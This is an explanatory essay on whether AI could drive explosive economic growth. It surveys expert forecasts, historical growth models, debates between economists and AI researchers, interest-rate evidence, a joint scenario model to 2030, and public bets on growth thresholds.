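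The AI-company employees who answered the survey may not be typical. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 names at AI companies, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Bayesian Investor wonders whether only those who saw the least impact from AI were willing to take it. People who expect an upheaval could also have been more likely to respond, since they have a reason to say so. Few economists responded either, and only two came from the study's group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

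### Other surveys of economists

A larger sample of AI experts gives similar results. From February 9 to March 2, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, asked a shorter version of the questions. Karger and colleagues report that its 126 AI experts gave a median forecast of 6.0 percent growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The median was 5.5 percent for 51 computer scientists and 4.0 percent for 54 economists.

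Those economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in the main study. The difference may be due to the later date as well as the different panel members. Both surveys closed before OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, so the probabilities are probably out of date. Forecasts of the effects of rapid progress should stay current longer because they already assume more capable AI.

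In late 2025, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panels of prominent economists whether they agreed that AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European panel's results were almost the same.

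Acemoglu was among the few who disagreed. He wrote that applications that could produce such growth "aren't around yet" and that complex organizations would need time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought the statistics would probably understate them at first.

The Clark Center didn't define "substantial", so respondents who agreed could have had very different amounts in mind. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed and thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate but well below what Goldman Sachs expects after wide adoption.

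## What past growth rates suggest, and how much weight they deserve

Economists consider even an extra half percentage point of annual growth large because US growth has changed so little. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown at an unusually steady rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, and none raised the growth rate permanently. A forecaster who knew only this history would expect that AI won't either.

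Leading growth economists seem to expect growth of about 2 percent a year this century, mostly within a range of 1 to 4 percent. almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that Tamay Besiroglu described a survey with these results at a Stanford seminar in October 2025. The economists surveyed included Angus Deaton, Robert Gordon and Jones.

The record shows how fast the economy grew with these technologies, but not how fast it would have grown without them. If ideas keep getting harder to find, an economy may need a stream of major inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent a year, and AI may be the next one. Jones expects AI to at least sustain that rate. He also thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He wrote this before he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic in June 2026.

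### Why growth models produce steady growth

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) how the standard growth model came to predict a constant rate. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, people invest part of what they produce in machines and skills, but technology improves at a fixed rate, such as 1 percent a year, however rich the society becomes. Extra investment raises growth for a while, but growth then returns to a pace set by technology and population. The model fitted the experience of industrial countries and left later researchers to explain where new technology comes from.

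Growth can accelerate if output is also invested in better technology. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles both inputs. Twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. After one more generation, output is 1,764.

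Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) shows that steady growth almost never happens in such a model unless the modeler assumes it. Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of steady growth. But US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and growth in income per person didn't fall with it. A rising number of researchers could have offset the decline, but no theory requires the two trends to cancel out.

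The steady record also affects which forecasts look reasonable. Economists choose a model's settings to reproduce past growth, and they rightly reject settings that would have given the United States 10 percent growth in the 1990s. This is a good test of a model of an economy where people do most of the essential work, but a much weaker one once machines can do that work. Korinek and Suh's model passes the test and still produces 18 percent growth after full automation.

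### Accelerating growth over thousands of years

Over longer periods, growth has sped up enormously. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 1998) describes this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. The table gives the results of Hanson's preferred model from the paper's May 2000 revision. No earlier economy is available for comparison with hunting, so Hanson compares its growth with that of animal brains.

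| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | no earlier mode |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If another growth mode follows and growth speeds up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson explains the jumps by suggesting that a faster way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. The new sector can grow quickly for a long time before it is large enough to affect the economy as a whole. He adds that most fast-growing sectors never transform the economy, because their growth slows when the economy's size limits them.

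Hanson's preferred model has not predicted well so far. It implies world growth of about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, halfway through the slow transition to the industrial mode, but actual growth averaged 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019. And if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

Roodman fits a smooth acceleration instead. In its simplest form, his model is

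growth rate of output = s × (output)^B,

where s is a constant. He estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. He then adds random shocks, to allow for events such as plagues and wars, and fits the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Taken literally, it has output becoming infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years, and puts the chance that this never happens at 1 in 10^69. That tiny number takes account of chance and of uncertainty about s and B, but not of the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

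Roodman reports two signs that the model is wrong. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the paths the model generates from earlier data, so the model doesn't fully explain the industrial revolution. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicts. On the simple curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy grows about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually only doubled.

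A similar curve has already failed to predict world population. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one in 1960, and their curve reached an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. Roodman thinks they were joking. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

### How poor the early data are

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 per person. Much of the population data comes from two historians, McEvedy and Jones, who joked that they had only occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

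Even modest errors matter at such low growth rates. If an estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of two, average growth over the next thousand years changes by about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is nearly as much as the growth rate of Hanson's farming mode. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a commenter who appears to be Roodman concedes that with data this bad, advanced mathematics may give no more insight than an informal argument.

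The data are good enough to show that growth is much faster now than before 1800, but not whether it rose smoothly or in jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that jumps would raise the question of whether another is possible. The steady growth of the last 150 years counts against a smooth acceleration, but it is what we would expect in the middle of one of Hanson's growth modes.

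The odds of another growth acceleration also depend on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Roodman counts at least two major accelerations in the last 10,000 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another in the next 75 years is about 1.5 percent. Hanson measures the gaps between accelerations in doublings of output, and by that measure the next one is overdue.

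Roodman reads his model's infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a forecast. Innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not a very large increase. When he adds exhaustible natural resources to the model, the simulated explosion turns into a collapse. He considers AI the most likely cause of another acceleration.

Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* suggests a way to reconcile the two records. In the semi-endogenous models he finds most plausible, it is unsurprising that growth hasn't accelerated since 1880, but growth would speed up if higher output again led to more people or, as in his later work, to more AI workers. This explanation relies much less on ancient data than an extrapolation does, because it identifies what changed and what would have to change for growth to accelerate again.

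### Whether growth has ever jumped by 30 points

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out a future increase. He adds that growth has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so a rise to 30 percent would have a precedent. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, disputes this precedent in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* (2021), because the tenfold figure depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows.

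| Ancient growth rate | Ratio of 3% to that rate | Growth after another rise by the same ratio | Percentage points added so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 3 |

The last column barely changes. Jones concludes from history that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, and that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened. He is confident that growth used to be close to zero, because people can't live below a minimum income. Average US income is about 100 times that minimum. At 2 percent growth a year, income rises 100-fold in 233 years, so growth can't have been that fast for much longer than that.

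Jones also finds 30 percent growth hard to imagine in practice. Income per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounds this to 1,000), and the economy would have to replace its equipment repeatedly while the owners and workers who lost out tried to stop the changes. Even automating every task might not be enough, because growth that fast may also require new inventions. More self-driving cars, for example, wouldn't get anyone across town faster unless someone invented a faster vehicle.

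Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600. One says that growth has risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so it could rise tenfold again. The other answers that history supports an increase of only about 0.3 points, and that 3 percent growth is absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson takes this as a reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth for sounding absurd, but not as proof that it is possible.

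The example refutes the rule that growth can never rise by more percentage points than it has before, since that rule would have excluded the industrial revolution. But Davidson chose the date knowing what came next. An economist who made the same argument in 1900 would not yet have seen growth rise tenfold.

Davidson suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, so that the ratio can't become infinite. This condition still doesn't single out 30 percent. Hanson's farming mode meets it with growth of 0.076 percent a year, and recent world growth is almost 50 times that. Another rise by the same factor would take growth to about 180 percent a year.

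Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson points to the living standards of the rich. If AI let everyone spend $1 million a year within 18 years, world income would rise a hundredfold, or about 30 percent a year. Jones answers that poor countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson hasn't explained how AI would fix these. Davidson replies that skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there, so skilled AI labor could help a lot.

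Davidson agreed to rely less on the tenfold ratio. Jones accepted that he had overstated the comparison with all of human history, because much early progress supported more people instead of higher incomes. Jones still thought a century of 30 percent growth, which would multiply income by 250 billion, was practically the same as a singularity. But he found a decade of it more plausible, and Davidson agreed that 30 percent growth becomes less likely the longer it has to last.

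### Weak evidence and strong starting beliefs

In August 2026, Asterisk Magazine published an essay on why years of such exchanges have persuaded so few people. It has no personal byline, but the author describes taking part as a skeptic in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, and is probably the economist Matt Clancy. The author argues that both sides' arguments are weak, so people reasonably keep beliefs they formed from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. The main example is Jones and Tonetti's model, which gives ordinary or explosive growth depending on the assumptions.

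Bayes' rule shows how this can happen without anyone being unreasonable. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 2.5 percent chance of explosive growth this century and Ben thinks there is a 25 percent chance, close to the medians the essay reports for superforecasters and AI experts after a 2022 tournament. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Each of them doubles the odds:

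Ana: 0.025/0.975 × 2 = 0.051, a probability of 4.9%

Ben: 0.25/0.75 × 2 = 0.667, a probability of 40%

Ana and Ben agree about what the evidence means, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 22.5 to 35 percentage points. To reach the probability Ben started with, Ana would need evidence that is 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

| Independent results, each doubling the odds | Ana | Ben |
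|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 45% | 91% |
| 10 | 96% | 99.7% |

Weak evidence moves people who disagree toward agreement if enough of it accumulates and each result is independent. Ten growth models that share the same equations don't count as ten independent results. A decade of data on how much work firms have automated would come much closer to that standard.

The essay acknowledges that its argument is partly circular, because it judges the strength of arguments by whether they change minds. People can also cling to their views despite strong evidence. The models may be more useful than the essay suggests. Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on how fast machines improve, so Ana and Ben can use the model to identify which data should change their minds, even though it can't supply those data.

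### What interest rates imply

Financial markets provide another kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors would save less if they expected explosive growth, because they would soon be much richer, or if they expected AI to cause human extinction, because they would have no future to save for. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. These rates were not especially high when the paper was written, which suggests that investors expected neither outcome in the next few decades.

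Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-protected bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But these bonds are fairly new and the periods overlap, so there are few independent observations. Stock prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

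Interest rates are much better evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth than against a small chance of it. In a simple version of the theory, where each extra percentage point of guaranteed growth adds a point to the interest rate, certainty of ten years of 30 percent growth instead of 2 percent would add more than 20 points to the ten-year rate. A 10 percent chance of the same boom would add only about one point. The effect is so small because a bond's payoff would be worth little to people the boom had already made rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the outcomes without a boom.

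Other forces can easily hide a one-point change. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data center construction is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over AI's effect on rates, and one governor has argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies are pulling rates down.

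Chow and colleagues repeated their argument in a 2026 version of their paper, but bond markets have not reacted to AI progress as that argument might suggest. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. By Chow and colleagues' logic, the releases made investors expect less growth, less danger, or both.

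Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence that it won't happen, because investors may be relying on the same 150 years of steady growth as the economists.

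## Debates, joint models and wagers between the two camps

Since 2021, people who disagree about explosive growth have reviewed each other's work, debated in print, forecast together, built a model together and bet against each other. Both sides have conceded points on particular arguments, but they have changed their probability estimates much less.

### Economists' reviews of Davidson's report

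Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause explosive growth this century. He got this figure by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives in time (more than 30 percent) by the chance that explosive growth follows (more than one third). He also gave at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow by 2100 until the world economy doubled only about every 50 years.

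Davidson knew that few economists expected anything like this. His full report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) cites a survey in which every expert was at least 90 percent sure that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average through 2100. But the survey had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and hadn't mentioned AI. Open Philanthropy then asked economists to review Davidson's argument, and their reviews showed what they thought after reading the case for fast growth.

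One reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in world output at roughly zero, even with AI that can do every job, but put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20 percent. The reviewer expected people to work less as they got richer. If productivity grew 30 percent a year and a third of that reached wages, pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could retire. Because people want only so many refrigerators, the reviewer also expected them to spend their extra income on things that are deliberately slow to make, such as handmade suits.

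Davidson replied that if machines did the work, output wouldn't fall when people worked less. He added that average world income is only about a sixth of the American average, and that people might want endless numbers of robots to do medical research. The reviewer accepted much of this, saying that demand from poor countries could stay strong for a long time, that people will probably always want better health, and that productivity might rise 100- or 1,000-fold before leveling off.

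These concessions are hard to reconcile with a probability of zero. At 30 percent a year, an economy grows sixfold in 7 years and 1,000-fold in 26. The reviewer expected such increases to take decades or centuries, but a distant limit on demand doesn't explain why growth would be slow before the economy reaches that limit.

Another reviewer also thought there was a limit to how much people could consume, but found explosive growth for a few decades conceivable. The reviewer set a rough maximum of $4 billion for one person's yearly consumption, based on how much Bill Gates's wealth had recently grown in a year. Average world output per person, then about $23,000, would reach that level after 46 years of 30 percent annual growth, or about 600 years at 2 percent. After that, there might be little reason to keep growing.

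The more skeptical reviewer also objected to treating past acceleration as the starting point. The reviewer gave the example of a daughter who had tripled her weight in her first year and, at that rate, would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson answered that he had meant to present steady and accelerating growth as two competing defaults, and he edited the report's abstract to clarify this. The discussion improved the arguments but, like his exchange with Benjamin Jones about historical precedent, didn't produce agreement. Davidson later wrote that two reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, and that he still disagreed with them.

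### The 2023 debate

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated AI's effect on growth in *The Great Inflection?*, published in Asterisk in June 2023. Clancy studies the economics of innovation and worked at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch AI. They asked whether, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would be at least ten times its average over the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65 percent chance. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability on growth close to the tenfold threshold.

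Clancy used Aghion, Jones and Jones's bottleneck model of research. In his version, machines take over 1 percent of research tasks a year, which frees people to work on the rest, but research also gets 1 percent harder each year. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays steady unless automation speeds up greatly or becomes complete.

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires one or the other, so he and Clancy debated how quickly AI would take over tasks. Besiroglu argued that even if people kept 25 percent of tasks forever, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100. The formula from Erdil and Besiroglu's later paper gives a factor of 16 if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. Output would then grow 32 percent a year if the automation took 10 years, but only 3 percent a year if it took a century. Besiroglu concluded that Clancy had to expect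 automation to take roughly a century.

Clancy thought history supported such a slow pace. Machines had already replaced many dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators, and rising wages had always rewarded inventors for automating the remaining work, yet growth hadn't accelerated. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes to the rest, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. He added that companies could also improve AI by buying more computing power, and said the computing used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade and grown 100-million-fold. (Doubling at that pace gives only a millionfold increase.) Clancy pointed out that economic growth had not responded so far.

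Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, new drugs need trials, many professions require licenses, and an AI system might have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice because the necessary data don't exist yet. Some of the extra intelligence would also go into contests where rivals' efforts cancel out, such as advertising. Besiroglu replied that with enough resources, engineers could launch many test rockets at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. He said a scarce material would matter only if it was vital, had no substitute and could not be produced in much larger amounts.

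Clancy accepted that no single obstacle would be enough, but thought that together they would be. He considered many of Besiroglu's answers speculative and didn't trust growth models so far outside the conditions they were built for. But that distrust is a reason for uncertainty in both directions, so his low probability depends on the historical record. Besiroglu ended by calling any probability between 25 and 75 percent reasonable, assuming AGI arrives. Clancy suggested meeting again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and 6 years at 20 percent.

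### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exchange, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

One question was whether the world economy would grow by 15 percent in any year before 2100. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25 percent. The odds implied by the AI experts' median were therefore about 6 times the superforecasters' at the start and 13 times at the end.

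The forecasters' record so far doesn't favor either side, though it is limited evidence about a question that runs to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

In a follow-up "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each and still did not converge. They mainly discussed whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity, so the result bears only indirectly on growth. But their failure to converge makes it less likely that the two sides disagree simply because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

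### A joint model of the years to 2030

A shared model might do better than debate, because people using it have to say which number they disagree about. Potlogea and Ho describe GATE as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published another attempt, in which Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three coauthors try to express disagreements about AI's economic effects in terms of a few measurable quantities. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

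They divide American workers into those whose work AI can affect (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62 percent of employment) and those whose work it can't. As in Korinek and Suh's model, σ is 0.5. The table gives the main inputs and results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
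| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
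| Wage in office and professional work | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three inputs determine most of the effect on productivity, through a version of the formula Acemoglu used:

TFP gain ≈ labor's share of income × work AI can affect × share done with AI × gain per task.

With the gain per task in logarithms, the substantial scenario gives an effect on TFP of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Each of the last three factors is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, which together makes the effect on TFP 20 times as large. Forecasters who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore predict very different effects.

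The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In it, AI does 4 percent of human work, compared with his 4.6 percent of tasks, and raises TFP by 0.7 percent. The main difference is that the scenario reaches this point by 2030, while Acemoglu allows ten years.

Extra investment adds to the gain in GDP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in what capital earns brings forth 3 percent more of it. They chose a fairly high number because investors around the world can finance computing capacity and build it within a year or two. The extreme scenario depends heavily on this assumption:

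| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | GDP in 2030 | Average wage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% (default) | +32% | +10% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% |
| unlimited | +43% | +30% |

When capital is scarce, its owners collect more of the gains and workers can end up worse off, even though the economy is larger.

AI speeds up research only slightly in the model because research gets the same share of GDP as it would without AI, and so grows only when GDP does. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67, which leaves it just 0.6 percent higher by 2030. A permanent increase in research of that size would eventually raise the stock by about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

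The model also has no equation for AI that improves AI. Korinek and colleagues write that any such gains are "hard-coded" into the assumed productivity gain per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model therefore assumes the size of gains that many takeoff modelers are trying to work out.

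The model has other omissions that matter for explosive growth. It stops at 2030 mainly because it doesn't include advances in robotics. It doesn't separate computing power from other capital or include people's decisions about how much to save. It also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes caused by AI, and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs.

Because AI never affects physical work in the model, output has a ceiling. Even if AI did all office and professional work for free, the economy could become only about seven times as large, once displaced workers had found other jobs and investors had built all the capital they wanted. Reaching that ceiling within ten years would take growth of 22 percent a year. The model can therefore produce very fast growth only temporarily.

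### Whether the joint model reconciles the camps

For forecasts to 2030, the model turns much of the dispute into a choice of inputs. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu and someone who expects a rapid takeoff can enter their own numbers and see which ones matter. Some of those numbers will become clearer before 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of human work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent. On the paths they assume, the 1.4 percent rises to about 2 percent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.

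Running people's expectations about AI through the model can also reveal gaps in their reasoning. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs. They ran the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question through the model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The surveys reached different people, and the public may expect obstacles that the model leaves out. But many people may expect a lot from AI without having thought about how it would affect growth.

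The model doesn't resolve the main disagreements about longer-run growth. Its equations don't allow for automated research that speeds up further research, robots that do physical work, or investors putting a much larger share of output into computing, so a takeoff modeler who expects any of these can't enter them as inputs.

The economists who commented on a draft disagreed in familiar ways. They included Acemoglu, Benjamin Jones, Moll, Restrepo, Tonetti and Cunningham, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the results. Anthropic reports, without saying who held which view, that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

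### Bets on explosive growth

The two sides can bet on growth without sharing a model, as long as they agree on what to measure. The economist Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes two such bets made in 2023. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, bet Ted Sanders and then Caplan that the world's real output would rise at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in some year before 2043. Sanders also loses if world energy use rises that much. In both bets, Barnett would win four times what he would lose. Caplan and Barnett set the stakes in shares of an American stock index, because a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum if Barnett were right.

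Caplan expects political obstacles to stop explosive growth. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But Barnett needs a rise of only 30 percent to win their bet, so Caplan is arguing against much faster growth than the bet requires.

Moll, whose baseline is 4 to 5 percent annual growth, made a larger bet in August 2026. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems don't count as people even if statisticians include them in the population.

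| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to set money aside. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. The bet ends as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. If that hasn't happened by early 2034, Moll and Ho win.

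The odds imply a break-even probability. If p is the chance of fast growth, MacAskill gains $40,000 with probability p and loses $10,000 with probability 1 − p. He breaks even when

40,000p = 10,000(1 − p), so p = 1/5, or 20 percent.

MacAskill would gain $2,500 on average if the probability were 25 percent, and Moll would gain $7,500 on average if it were 5 percent. On these terms, the fast-growth side should think the probability is above 20 percent and Moll and Ho should think it is below, but the bet doesn't show how far from 20 percent either side's estimate is.

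Even the 20 percent figure assumes that a dollar is equally useful with and without explosive growth. If everyone becomes much richer, an extra dollar will probably matter less. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability would rise to one third. Moll could then sensibly accept the bet even if he thought fast growth had a 30 percent chance. Adjusting the stakes for consumer prices doesn't solve this problem, but Caplan and Barnett's use of stocks may partly solve it.

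*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, takes the wager as a sign of real disagreement and favors Moll. But the bet's threshold is well above the growth Moll expects. If income per person grew 10 percent a year for seven years, it would nearly double, and Moll would still win even though growth was more than twice as fast as Moll expects. Of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, only the extreme one would have the fast-growth side winning by the start of 2030, and only narrowly.

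The bet will also be much more informative if fast growth happens than if it doesn't. Suppose 15 percent growth by 2033 has a 30 percent chance under one theory and a 2 percent chance under another. If growth reaches 15 percent, that result is 15 times as likely under the first theory. If it doesn't, the result is only 1.4 times as likely under the second, and someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s would have little reason to reconsider.
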